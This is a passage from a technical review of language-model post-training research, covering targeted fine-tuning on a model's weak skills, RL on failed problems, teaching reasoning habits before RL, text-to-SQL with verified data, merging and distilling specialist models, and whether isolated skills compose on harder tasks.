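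| Training data | MATH | Difficult MATH | GSM8K | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 18.2 | 73.0 | 21.7 | 33.3 | 30.5 |
| Original training set | 44.8 | 22.9 | 75.1 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 31.1 |
| Rewritten solutions | 45.2 | 23.9 | 77.8 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| Hardest questions | 45.6 | 24.9 | 78.2 | 21.6 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Similar questions, selected | 46.0 | 26.5 | 76.6 | 21.6 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
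| Similar questions, new | 48.8 | 27.3 | 78.4 | 22.7 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| Missing skills, selected (STAT-Sel) | 51.5 | 26.6 | 80.2 | 24.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 |
| Missing skills, new (STAT-Syn) | 50.2 | 31.7 | 79.2 | 23.9 | 40.0 | 37.2 |

STAT-Syn also raised the MATH score from 55.8% to 59.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 26.0% to 34.5% for the smallest Llama. The benefit lasted through later RL. The larger Llama averaged 31.8% with GRPO alone and 41.3% with GRPO after STAT-Syn. Qwen gained less from the combination. It reached 44.6% with STAT-Syn alone, 46.0% with GRPO alone, and 48.4% with both.

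He and colleagues examined individual skills in the smallest Llama. STAT beat every SFT control on questions that use each of the model's ten most frequently missing skills, and accuracy rose by more than 10% on five of those skills. The largest gains were in basic skills such as calculation and handling algebraic expressions. Some controls made the model worse at algebraic manipulation and modular arithmetic.

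The targeting was less precise than the procedure suggests. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on only 43% of the missing skills. He and colleagues consider this significant agreement for such a detailed list, but it means that many of the practice questions probably addressed something other than the real fault. STAT-Sel also used more than half of the 7,500 training questions, so it changed the emphasis of the training set without narrowing it much. For the smallest Llama, the reward model flagged about 90% or more of the questions in each of five subjects, so that model's profile of weaknesses must have been close to a profile of the whole validation set.

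### Skills taken from activations

A list of skills written by people, or by a language model using human categories, may not match the way a particular model organises its reasoning. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, therefore take the skills from the model's activations. They run each worked solution through the model and average the activations over all its tokens, which gives one long list of numbers, $a_i$, for solution $i$. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each solution gets a score for each direction $w_k$:

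$$s_{i,k} = \frac{a_i \cdot w_k}{\lVert a_i \rVert\,\lVert w_k \rVert}$$

The researchers treated the two ends of each direction as two skills. They had GPT-5 describe the solutions at each end. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first direction ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. The third ran from short arithmetic answers to long rigorous proofs. Qwen2.5-3B gave different directions for the same solutions.

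To decide which end of which direction to train on, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples from each. Across 20 such skills in Llama, the results of this pilot correlated with those of full SFT at 0.73. They then trained on the examples that scored highest for the best skill. Unlike STAT, this method aims to find the kind of example that helps a model most, which may not be the kind it gets wrong.

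Training Llama on 25,000 examples chosen this way gave 49.3% on MATH-500, compared with 41.4% for 25,000 random examples from the same pool. The average over three tests was 45.1%, compared with 40.7% for random examples and 43.8% for the most difficult ones. Kang and colleagues also compared their method, AutoSkill, with STAT on Qwen2.5-3B, using about 10,000 examples for each.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | Average |
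|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 50.0 | 86.0 | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| STAT-Sel | 31.0 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 |
| STAT-Syn | 59.0 | 85.0 | 25.0 | 56.3 |
| AutoSkill | 60.8 | 84.5 | 28.0 | 57.8 |

AutoSkill's lead over STAT-Syn is small. AutoSkill and the random baseline used long solutions by strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, while STAT used shorter solutions from other sources. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the suitability of the solutions may matter as much as the skill profile.

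The result for STAT-Sel is also hard to reconcile with the original study, where the same student scored 82.3% on GSM8K after training on STAT-Sel data. But the training recipes were very different. Kang and colleagues made one pass through the data with 256 examples per update, which is only about 40 updates to the weights. He and colleagues made three passes with eight examples per update, which is up to about 3,600 updates. The comparison therefore doesn't show that skills from activations are better targets than human-labelled ones. The advantage over random examples is better evidence, because that comparison used the same pool and recipe.

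### Aiming RL at failed problems

STAT decides what to teach before training begins. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, use RL itself to find the weaknesses. They first train a model with GRPO on ordinary mathematics problems and record its accuracy $a_t$ on each problem in every pass $t$ through the data. A problem counts as a weakness if

$$\max_t a_t < 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{slope}(a_1,\dots,a_T) < 0$$

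so the model never solved it in half of its attempts and was getting worse at it. Taken literally, this rule leaves out problems that the model fails every time, because their slope is zero.

The researchers sort the failed problems by category, such as geometry or intermediate algebra, and extract the concepts involved. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then combines these concepts into new problems, with more for the categories where the model being trained fails most. A reasoning model answers each new problem several times, and the researchers drop the problem if fewer than half of the answers agree. They also drop problems that are too easy or too hard for the model being trained, typically keeping those it solves in 25–75% of attempts. They then add about 40,000 new problems to the original ones for a second round of GRPO.

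Compared with the same amount of further training on the original problems, this raised the average over eight mathematics tests from 46.7% to 56.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 60.7% to 68.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points. These averages use a single attempt at each AIME question. On AIME 2025, the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 6.7% to 40.0% with a single attempt, but only from 24.6% to 31.8% over 32 attempts. Using the 32-attempt figures for both years of AIME reduces the average gain from 10.0 to 8.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 7.7 to 4.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

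The gains varied by category. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 20% more of its previously failed problems in intermediate algebra, and 5% more in each of geometry and precalculus. These were its three weakest areas, which is some evidence that the targeting worked. It trained on each original problem only a quarter as often as the model trained only on the original set, so what it learned from the new problems must have carried over.

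Liang and colleagues also tested targeting without writing new problems. They selected 40,000 problems from Big-Math, either at random or by similarity to the model's failures, and training on the similar problems gave better results. The model quickly learned to solve the random problems every time, after which they gave GRPO no further training signal. Some of the advantage of targeting may therefore come simply from finding problems that are hard enough.

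Another of their experiments compared difficulty levels. Easy new problems, which the model already solved in 5 to 7 of 8 attempts, gave the fastest early gains, but progress soon stopped. Medium problems (3 to 5 of 8) and hard ones (1 to 4 of 8) gave slower gains that continued for longer, and the gains from hard problems lasted longest. The experiment ran for only 200 steps.

Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* (August 2026) examines difficulty in a different kind of task, producing structured output from ABO, a public dataset of product listings. It compares SFT alone with SFT followed by GRPO and concludes that room for improvement isn't enough to make GRPO worthwhile. One reason may be that a model has the most room to improve on problems it always fails, and GRPO gets no signal from those. Choosing training data by a model's weaknesses can therefore select the problems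 it can't learn from through RL.

Difficulty can also be a sign of a bad question. Liang and colleagues show a synthetic problem in which the midpoint of a triangle's side divides it into unequal parts. The model's accuracy on this problem was 0%, so the filter would remove it. But their example of a hard problem, which the model got right in 6.25% of attempts, is also impossible, because it has a line that passes through the centre of a circle and is tangent to the same circle. A problem can therefore be nonsensical even if the model's answer occasionally matches the reference answer.

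### Teaching a habit before RL

If a model never checks its work, training it on more problems won't necessarily teach it to. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) taught models such habits before applying RL. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

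After the same RL training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60% of Countdown puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%, although both started at a similarly low level. Before RL, Qwen already often checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts, while Llama hardly did. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on a small number of Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that used backtracking, either alone or together with checking, subgoals or working backwards from the target. RL then improved Llama about as much as it had improved Qwen.

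One control removed the reasoning from the examples, and another replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Llama then reached only about 30–35% after RL, so longer answers alone didn't help. In a third test, every example showed the right behaviours but ended in a wrong answer, and Llama did as well after RL as it had with correct examples.

This resembles the result of Misra and colleagues, whose model learned well from GRPO after SFT on wrong sums. A wrong Countdown solution still shows how to try a combination, reject it and try another, and many of its calculations can be correct. RL then rewards only attempts that reach the target, so it can correct the answers while keeping the search method. SFT on wrong answers would be much riskier without RL afterwards.

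When the examples had shown all four habits, RL made checking and backtracking more common, and setting subgoals and working backwards rarer. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to depend on the task. In Countdown it is easy to try another combination, but many practical problems don't allow such easy retries.

To avoid using examples based on the game itself, they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the four behaviours and rewritten as questions with reasoning and answers. RL then raised Llama to about Qwen's level on Countdown. An equal amount of rewritten text with few of these behaviours produced little improvement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues likewise found that targeted pretraining data strongly influenced how well RL worked, more than model size did.

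There is good evidence that developers can choose training data to teach a model a habit it lacks. But a habit such as backtracking helps with many kinds of problem, so teaching it is less targeted than fixing one faulty rule.

### Text-to-SQL

Developers of commercial systems often care about one ability, and a weakness in it may come from the training data they already have. One example is text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. People score 92.96% on BIRD, a realistic benchmark for this task. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), published in August with the company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a score of 82% for the best system on the public leaderboard and scores in the mid-80s for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

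Most systems on that leaderboard make separate model calls to find the relevant columns, write the query and fix it. Zhu and colleagues instead trained one model with RL on checkable answers. They first audited 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found that 52.1% of the reference queries were wrong. A wrong reference can cause RL to penalize correct queries and reward incorrect ones.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), a technical report, found that training on the original data lowered the starting model's accuracy by 7.0% and 5.0% on two versions of the test. Training on expert-verified data raised it by 7.2% and 5.0%, although the original set was 3.8 times as large. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, suggests, based on the project's results, that checking data may now help more than designing more complex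 systems.

The second change was to the reward. The usual checker runs the model's query and compares the result with the reference query's result, but a faulty query can return the right result by luck. For example, if a question asks for customers who ordered in 2025 and the test database contains only orders from 2025, a query that does not filter by year passes. The usual reward also does not depend on whether the model used the background knowledge supplied with the question. Zhu and colleagues reshaped the reward to address both faults, which removed 24.6% and 38.0% of the errors that remained after training on verified data.

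The final model scored higher than humans when it wrote 16 queries per question and took its answer from the largest group of queries with matching results. This cost $0.56 per question. The human score is within the margin of error, so the model is best described as level with humans.

Ordinary RL clearly improved one practical ability here, but most of the improvement came from correcting the labels, which would probably help with almost any skill. The reshaped reward comes closer to repairing a specific weakness. Like the aneurysm inference, the faulty queries often led to the right result, and the researchers had to identify that pattern themselves before they could stop rewarding it.

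### Targeted practice or better data

STAT's controls allow a rough estimate of how much the targeting itself contributed. The table shows the average gain in points over the untrained student, excluding the two AIME tests because they have so few questions.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, rewritten solutions | +0.5 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
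| New questions similar to the failures | +1.9 | +3.2 | +1.5 |
| New questions on the missing skills (STAT-Syn) | +3.5 | +5.8 | +3.4 |

In all three student models, using similarity instead of skill labels still produces about half of the gain from STAT-Syn. The other half seems to depend on the labels, though the evaluations used a single seed, and training runs could plausibly differ by one or two points. Choosing data by skill therefore probably helps, beyond the benefit of new questions and better solutions.

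That still doesn't show that practice on a skill improves mainly that skill. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model only on solving equations and another only on counting problems, then test both copies on both skills. If the first copy gained 8 points on equations and 1 on counting, and the second did the reverse, the effect of the training would be specific. If each gained about 5 points on both, the effect would be general, even though the training was aimed at one skill. STAT and SwS each targeted all of a model's identified weaknesses at once, so their results can't distinguish between these cases.

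The nine tests in STAT and the eight in SwS are all in mathematics, so they would not detect the losses in instruction following that Huan and colleagues found after SFT on mathematics. A developer who used STAT to improve a model's algebra would still have to check its other abilities, and might need to mix in ordinary training data to protect them.

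## Can reasoning patterns be trained one at a time and then merged?

Researchers can train several copies of a model, each on one reasoning pattern, and then combine them, instead of training one model on all its weaknesses at once, as in STAT and SwS. In *Beyond 'Aha!'*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with deduction, induction and abduction, three forms of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished.

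### Three patterns and three puzzles

Each pattern infers one of three things (a rule, a hypothesis or an observation) from the other two. Suppose the rule is that ferns wilt without water, the hypothesis is that nobody watered this fern, and the observation is that it has wilted. Deduction infers the observation from the rule and the hypothesis. Induction infers the rule from many unwatered ferns that wilted. Abduction infers the hypothesis from the rule and the observation. Only the deduction is certain. The abduction, for example, could be wrong because a fern can also wilt from disease.

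| Pattern | What the model infers | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The observation | Find truth values that make every formula in a list true |
| Induction | The rule | Fill in the missing term of a sequence |
| Abduction | The hypothesis | Search backwards through a set of rules, from a goal to the facts that would support it |

In one easy deduction problem, "A or not C" and "exactly one of A and C" must both be true, so A is true and C is false. In an easy induction problem, the task is to find the next term of 1, −1, 2, 0, which is 3 because the sequence alternately subtracts 2 and adds 3. A program wrote the problems and checked the answers. A response scored +1 if it used the required format and −1 if it didn't. It then gained 2 points for a correct answer or lost 2 for a missing or unreadable one.

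The tasks fit the definitions only loosely. In the deduction task, the model must find the truth values, which count as the hypothesis in this scheme. In the published examples of the abduction task, the model receives rules and known facts and decides whether each goal follows, which is deduction done backwards. Training may therefore have given the three copies more similar skills than their names suggest.

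### From specialists to one model

Hu and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 problems each, and three copies of the 32-billion-parameter version on 4,000 each. They then merged the weights of the deduction, induction and abduction specialists:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 1.0\,\theta_{\text{deduction}} + 0.2\,\theta_{\text{induction}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{abduction}}$$

In the last stage, they trained the merged model with RL on mathematics problems and trained the original model the same way for comparison. The table shows the average score in percent over seven benchmarks, five in mathematics, one in coding and one in science.

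| Model | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3 | 44.6 |
| Deduction specialist | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| Induction specialist | 37.0 | 46.9 |
| Abduction specialist | 36.5 | 46.6 |
| Merged | 37.8 | 48.1 |
| Original, then mathematics RL | 37.8 | 47.4 |
| Merged, then mathematics RL | 39.0 | 48.8 |

Practice on artificial puzzles helped about as much as RL on mathematics itself. Ren and colleagues also saw transfer when their model improved at olympiad problems after training on a toy arithmetic game. The merged model kept a lead of 1.2 to 1.4 points after the mathematics training, though it had received more training in total.

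Much of the improvement at 7B probably has little to do with the individual patterns. On GPQA, the original model scored 27.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The three specialists scored between 31.5% and 33.0%, and the original model reached 33.0% after mathematics RL. GPQA accounts for about half of each specialist's average gain. Because all four kinds of training produced similar gains on it, the cause is more likely something they share, such as practice in giving an answer in the right form.

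A test that started from the base model supports the same conclusion. In the published version of the paper, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the base model averaged 21.9%, while the specialists trained from it averaged between 32.0% and 33.4%, whichever pattern they were trained on.

### What the merge added

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of over 10% for the whole method. That figure fits only an "oracle", which counts a problem as solved if any of the three specialists solves it. With 7B models, the average mathematics score was 38.8% for the original model, 41.0% for the merged model and 49.9% for the oracle. Using the oracle in practice would require already knowing which answer was right.

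The oracle also gets three attempts at each problem, and the paper doesn't compare it with three attempts by the original model. Suppose a model always solves 30% of problems and solves another 20% half of the time. It scores 40% with one attempt and 47.5% with three, with no change to the model. The oracle's lead may therefore come partly from the extra attempts rather than from specialists that complement one another.

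The deduction specialist also has 77% of the total weight in the merged model. At 32B, the merged model and the deduction specialist have the same average score. At 7B, the merged model beats the best specialist by 0.8 points, but the researchers compared weightings on benchmarks that also appear in the main results, which favours the merged model. The published version gives scores for other weightings on four mathematics tests. The original model averages 39.2% on these tests, the specialists between 39.6% and 40.4%, and the chosen merge 41.1%. A merge with equal weights averages 38.9%, below the original model and every specialist.

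A simpler alternative to merging is to train one model on all three tasks. The first version mentions this comparison but doesn't give the result. In the published version, Hu and colleagues describe trying it in two ways. When they introduced the tasks one after another, training became unstable at abduction. When they mixed the tasks in every batch, the reward soon stopped rising and the model ended up substantially weaker than the merged one. They suspect that the tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions, but they give no scores for either attempt and say they didn't search extensively for a better mixture. The two versions also name different algorithms for training the specialists, REINFORCE++ and GRPO, but report the same scores.

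The best evidence for merging comes from the last stage, mathematics RL. After this training, the 7B model averaged 43.5% on the four mathematics tests when it started from the merged model, compared with 41.7% from the original weights and between 41.6% and 42.1% from a single specialist. Merging the specialists after the mathematics training gave only 42.5%, perhaps because that training had made them more alike. Gaps this small could change in repeated runs, but they are hard to explain by the deduction specialist alone.

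None of this shows that the patterns can be trained separately. The researchers had a language model, o4-mini, look for each pattern in the written reasoning. Signs of deduction rose from 24.3% to 29.4% of responses in the deduction specialist, and signs of induction rose from 10.2% to 13.1% in the induction specialist. However, the paper doesn't report how much induction the deduction specialist used, or how much deduction the induction specialist used, and both figures are needed to judge locality.

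Two later studies suggest that the patterns overlap unevenly. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) found that gains in deduction carried over to other patterns in 12 of 16 cases, while gains in abduction came with gains in deduction in only four. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that RL on abduction hardly generalised beyond the kinds of problem in its data, and that deduction and abduction were one of the most closely linked pairs. Training deduction therefore seems to have broader effects than training abduction, which may not even improve performance on all abduction problems.

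### Why adding weight differences can work

Merging is easiest to understand through the differences between models. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights that all the specialists started from and $\theta_i$ for those of specialist $i$, the difference $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, called a task vector, records everything its training changed. A merge adds scaled differences to the starting weights:

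$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

The formula in *Beyond 'Aha!'* reduces to this one when its coefficients add up to 1. The paper's coefficients add up to 1.3, which would also enlarge all the original model's weights by 30%, so the merging software presumably rescaled the coefficients or applied them to the differences.

For small changes, the effect on a model's output is roughly linear. If $g(x)$ measures how sensitive an output for input $x$ is to each weight, two merged specialists change that output by about

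$$\lambda_1\, g(x)\cdot\tau_1 + \lambda_2\, g(x)\cdot\tau_2$$

On an input from the first specialist's task, the first term is what that specialist learned. Merging leaves this intact if $\lambda_1$ is 1 and the second term is close to zero. Otherwise, the specialists reinforce each other if the two terms have the same sign and interfere if they have opposite signs.

Scaling matters as much as interference. When three differences have little in common, averaging them leaves only a third of each, which may be why the equal merge of the three patterns did so badly. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) shows the same problem with five specialists in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The starting model averaged 48.0% over nine benchmarks. Averaging the specialists' weights raised this to 53.7%, while adding their scaled differences raised it to 60.2%.

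More elaborate methods try to settle conflicts weight by weight. TIES drops the smallest changes, and where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. It reached 61.0% with the five specialists but did worse than every other method in Hu and colleagues' tests, so its success depends on the specialists. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) argues that standard methods suit RL specialists poorly because RL changes few weights, which Mukherjee and colleagues also found. If only one of two specialists has changed a weight, averaging needlessly halves that change. The paper's proposed method, RAM, averages the changes that specialists share and strengthens those made by only one.

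McClendon (2026) compared merging with joint training in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. He trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the easiest tasks in AppWorld, a set of everyday jobs in simulated apps, another on harder tasks, and a third on both. He then merged the first two using TIES and RAM. On 168 test tasks, the two specialists completed 12.5% and 13.7%, the merged models 14.3% (TIES) and 15.5% (RAM), and the jointly trained model 16.1%. None of these differences is statistically significant.

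The two specialists' differences were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10 (1 means the same direction, 0 no relation). This left little conflict for either merging method to resolve, so both behaved much like averaging. On a finer score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the merged models got about 0.45, below the jointly trained model (0.54) and the better specialist (0.52). McClendon warns against reading much into this because each model comes from a single run, but it fits the idea that merging averages the specialists' competence instead of combining the best of each.

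### When unrelated changes still interfere

Two weight differences can be at right angles and still affect the same output. Suppose a model computes an output by multiplying each of two inputs, $h = (1, 1)$, by a weight and adding the results. Training one specialist raised the first weight by 1, and training the other raised the second by 1, so their weight differences are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. These differences are at right angles, but each raises the output by 1.

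Reasoning models often solve a problem but ignore instructions about the form of the answer. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by merging DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions better. Simple merging adds the instruct model's weight difference from the base model to the reasoning model. The main directions of the two models' weight differences had similarities below 0.1, so interference should have been slight. Yet in 6.4% of responses on IFEval, a test of instruction following, the simply merged model omitted the marker that ends its reasoning. Without the marker, the reasoning runs into the answer and can break instructions about length or format.

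Their remedy is to remove the part of the added difference that affects the model at these markers. For a single input $h$ to a layer, and a difference $\Delta$ in that layer's weights, the correction is

$$\Delta^{\perp} = \Delta\left(I - \frac{h h^\top}{h^\top h}\right), \qquad \text{so that}\quad \Delta^{\perp} h = 0$$

In the example above, $(0, 1)$ becomes $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which leaves the output for $(1, 1)$ unchanged but still adds 0.5 for the input $(0, 1)$, half of what the second specialist had learned to add. The method makes the same adjustment for all the inputs it records at the markers in 150 solutions. It then scales what remains, giving more weight to the parts of the network that attend most to instructions. These are the average scores.

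| Model | Instruction following | Reasoning and general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.9 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning model | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| SFT on the same small datasets | 45.1 | 49.5 |
| Simple addition | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| RAIN-Merging without the projection | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| RAIN-Merging | 48.1 | 55.6 |

The merge left no markers missing and took 21 minutes, compared with 120 for SFT. The gain in instruction following is somewhat inflated because the examples used for scaling came from IFEval, one of the four tests. Scores on IFEval rose by 7.8 points, and those on the other three tests rose by 2.7 on average. At 32 billion parameters, where the reasoning model already followed instructions almost as well as the instruction-tuned one, the average over the four tests rose by only 0.9 points.

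The projection is a simple way to achieve locality, but someone must first name the behaviour to protect and record where it happens. This is easy for a marker that always looks the same, but a pattern such as modus tollens would be much harder to protect because it has no fixed wording or position.

*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) protects against interference before the merge by briefly training each specialist to keep its predictions on its own task and to match the shared starting model on the other tasks. This improved the results of existing merging methods in image and language tests. The method amounts to training directly for locality, but only on the tasks the developer includes.

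### Specialists in commercial models

Large developers train specialist models and then distil them into one model, but they divide the specialists by subject rather than by reasoning pattern. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. Each started from the same base model and went through large-scale RL. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model, which performed only slightly worse than each specialist in its own subject. Further RL on a mixture of tasks closed the gap.

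In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the final model learns from its own answers instead. It answers a prompt, and a specialist teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point. Training minimises

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{i}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is the teacher, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. This is on-policy distillation. Unlike GRPO with a checker, it gives feedback on every token.

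Other developers have used similar methods. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes merging expert models in science and mathematics, in coding, and in agent tasks. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-Omni among the models that distil specialists into one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were instead trained on several domains together.

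Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the three routes in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, using the same five subjects and two Qwen3 models. The table gives the scores in percent, with averages over eight benchmarks. IFBench tests instruction following. In the specialist row, each benchmark's score comes from the specialist in that benchmark's subject.

| Model | AIME 2026, 4B | IFBench, 4B | Average, 4B | AIME 2026, 8B | IFBench, 8B | Average, 8B |
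|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 53.1 | 30.3 | 57.0 | 14.6 | 25.9 | 42.0 |
| Specialists | 58.4 | 49.0 | 63.9 | 39.9 | 42.8 | 53.8 |
| Merged weights | 61.6 | 41.0 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 53.7 |
| RL on all subjects together | 59.0 | 39.8 | 62.3 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 54.6 |
| Distillation | 57.5 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 53.2 |

The methods' average scores are close, but their results on individual abilities differ widely. Merging and mixed RL both beat the specialists in mathematics, because training in any one of mathematics, science and coding also helped the other two. Instruction following benefited little from training in other subjects, and merging kept only 57% to 66% of the specialist's gain on IFBench. Distillation kept at least 91%, though the distilled models seldom outperformed their teachers. This evidence suggests that distillation is better than merging for preserving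 a particular repair.

Mixed RL worked well here, which casts some doubt on the idea that separate abilities need separate training. *To Mix or To Merge* likewise found that mixed RL matched separate training followed by distillation while using 58% of the computing time. SFT on a mixture may be less dependable. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Differential Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Towards Better Diverse Reasoning Abilities* that training on several reasoning datasets, together or in turn, sometimes did better and sometimes worse than SFT on one dataset.

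Combining specialists also didn't extend what the models could do. When each model had 32 attempts at each AIME problem, Wu and colleagues could not distinguish any of the combined models from the starting model.

Distilling by subject is convenient because a developer can usually tell which teacher model should handle a prompt. Choosing a teacher by reasoning pattern is harder. A doctor may use abduction to suspect an aneurysm and deduction to work out what a scan would show if there were one, perhaps in the same sentence, so a model learning to do both would have no obvious single teacher.

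## Do skills learned in isolation combine on harder tasks?

Many problems require a model to use the result of one inference in the next. Training the model on each inference pattern separately, as the developers of merged specialists did, helps with such problems only if the model can also combine the patterns. In this research, an atomic skill is a single reusable operation, such as one calculation, and a composed task requires several of these operations, with later ones using the results of earlier ones.

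Early evidence suggested that skills learned in isolation don't combine well on harder tasks. In *Laying the Foundation First?*, Huang, He and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2-7B extra SFT on arithmetic, including how to multiply in stages, for example by splitting 12 × 43.5 into easier products. They then tested it on GSM8K problems rewritten with longer numbers. It solved 13.8% of them, compared with 13.6% for a model fine-tuned only on ordinary word problems. Adding word problems whose solutions used the staged method raised accuracy to 28.1%. Without the separate arithmetic training, adding those word problems gave 24.7%, so most of the gain came from training on problems that used the skill.

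### Tasks as graphs of skills

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked the same question about reinforcement learning. They describe each task as a dependency graph, where each node is one use of a skill and an arrow from one node to another means the second needs the first's result. This gives three levels of difficulty.

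| Level | Structure | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chain that repeats one skill | Insert several numbers into a list | Staying correct over many steps |
| 2 | A chain that mixes skills | Insert and delete in random order | Switching between skills |
| 3 | Branches that later merge | Split a list, summarise both halves, combine the summaries | Retrieving results from earlier branches |

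At the third level, the model must find, among other things, the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. For 3, −1, 4, −6, that sum is 3 − 1 + 4 = 6, which uses numbers from both halves of the list. The largest sum within the left half is 3, and within the right half it is 4. To get 6, the model has to retrieve the largest sum that ends at the middle (3 − 1 = 2) and the largest that starts there (4), and add them.

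The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, one only on atomic tasks and the other only on composed tasks. An example of an atomic task is inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might make that insertion, delete the first number and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both versions received a reward only for a correct final answer. The first two levels covered five data structures, including lists, search trees and heaps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. For composed tasks, the length was also the number of operations.

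### What each kind of practice improved

Atomic training often improved performance on atomic tasks, but it helped with composed tasks only marginally at the first level and barely at the second. Composed training improved performance on composed tasks at every level and mostly did about as well as atomic training on atomic tasks. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same asymmetry when tested at the second level.

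The contrast was greatest at the third level. After atomic training, accuracy on composed tasks quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew. The model with composed training did much better, though its accuracy also dropped steeply.

However, every version of the model was already nearly perfect at the third level's atomic tasks, so the model had almost nothing to learn from GRPO training on them. The result is good evidence that a model can have all the skills for a task and still fail to combine them, but weaker evidence about what happens when a model learns an atomic skill it lacked.

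The two versions also had different amounts of practice, because both went through 30 updates but a composed problem of length 8 contains eight operations and an atomic problem only one. Longer atomic training might have transferred better. Length also complicates the comparison, because a composed task is usually longer as well as more varied. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, warn that researchers often conflate the ability to combine skills with the ability to handle longer problems. The separate levels help distinguish the two abilities, since the first level involves only one skill.

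He and colleagues also tried SFT on composed tasks, using program-written worked solutions. The model did well on problems as long as those in training, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, more than it did with RL. The solutions came from fixed templates, which may have made the model imitate them especially rigidly.

Composed training had limited benefits when a task required something new. The trained model still outperformed the original on more lopsided search trees and more densely connected graphs. But training on ordinary search trees helped only a little with KD-trees, which sort points in two dimensions and so require a new operation. Training directly on KD-trees helped far more. Gains were also modest when the researchers described a search tree as a clinic's appointment book, even though the operations were the same.

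A pilot study of tool use found a similar asymmetry. Training on 300 requests that each needed one function call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on 300 requests that needed several calls worked well for both kinds. But these requests hardly count as composed tasks under the study's own definition. Looking up the weather in three cities, for example, takes three calls, but none of them uses the result of another. A model trained only on single calls may simply have learned to stop after one.

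### How small errors accumulate

Even a model that combines skills perfectly will fail more often on longer tasks. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it completes about 82% of 10-step tasks ($0.98^{10}$) and about 55% of 30-step tasks ($0.98^{30}$).

He and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require independent errors. For a task with $T$ steps,

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_T = \max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

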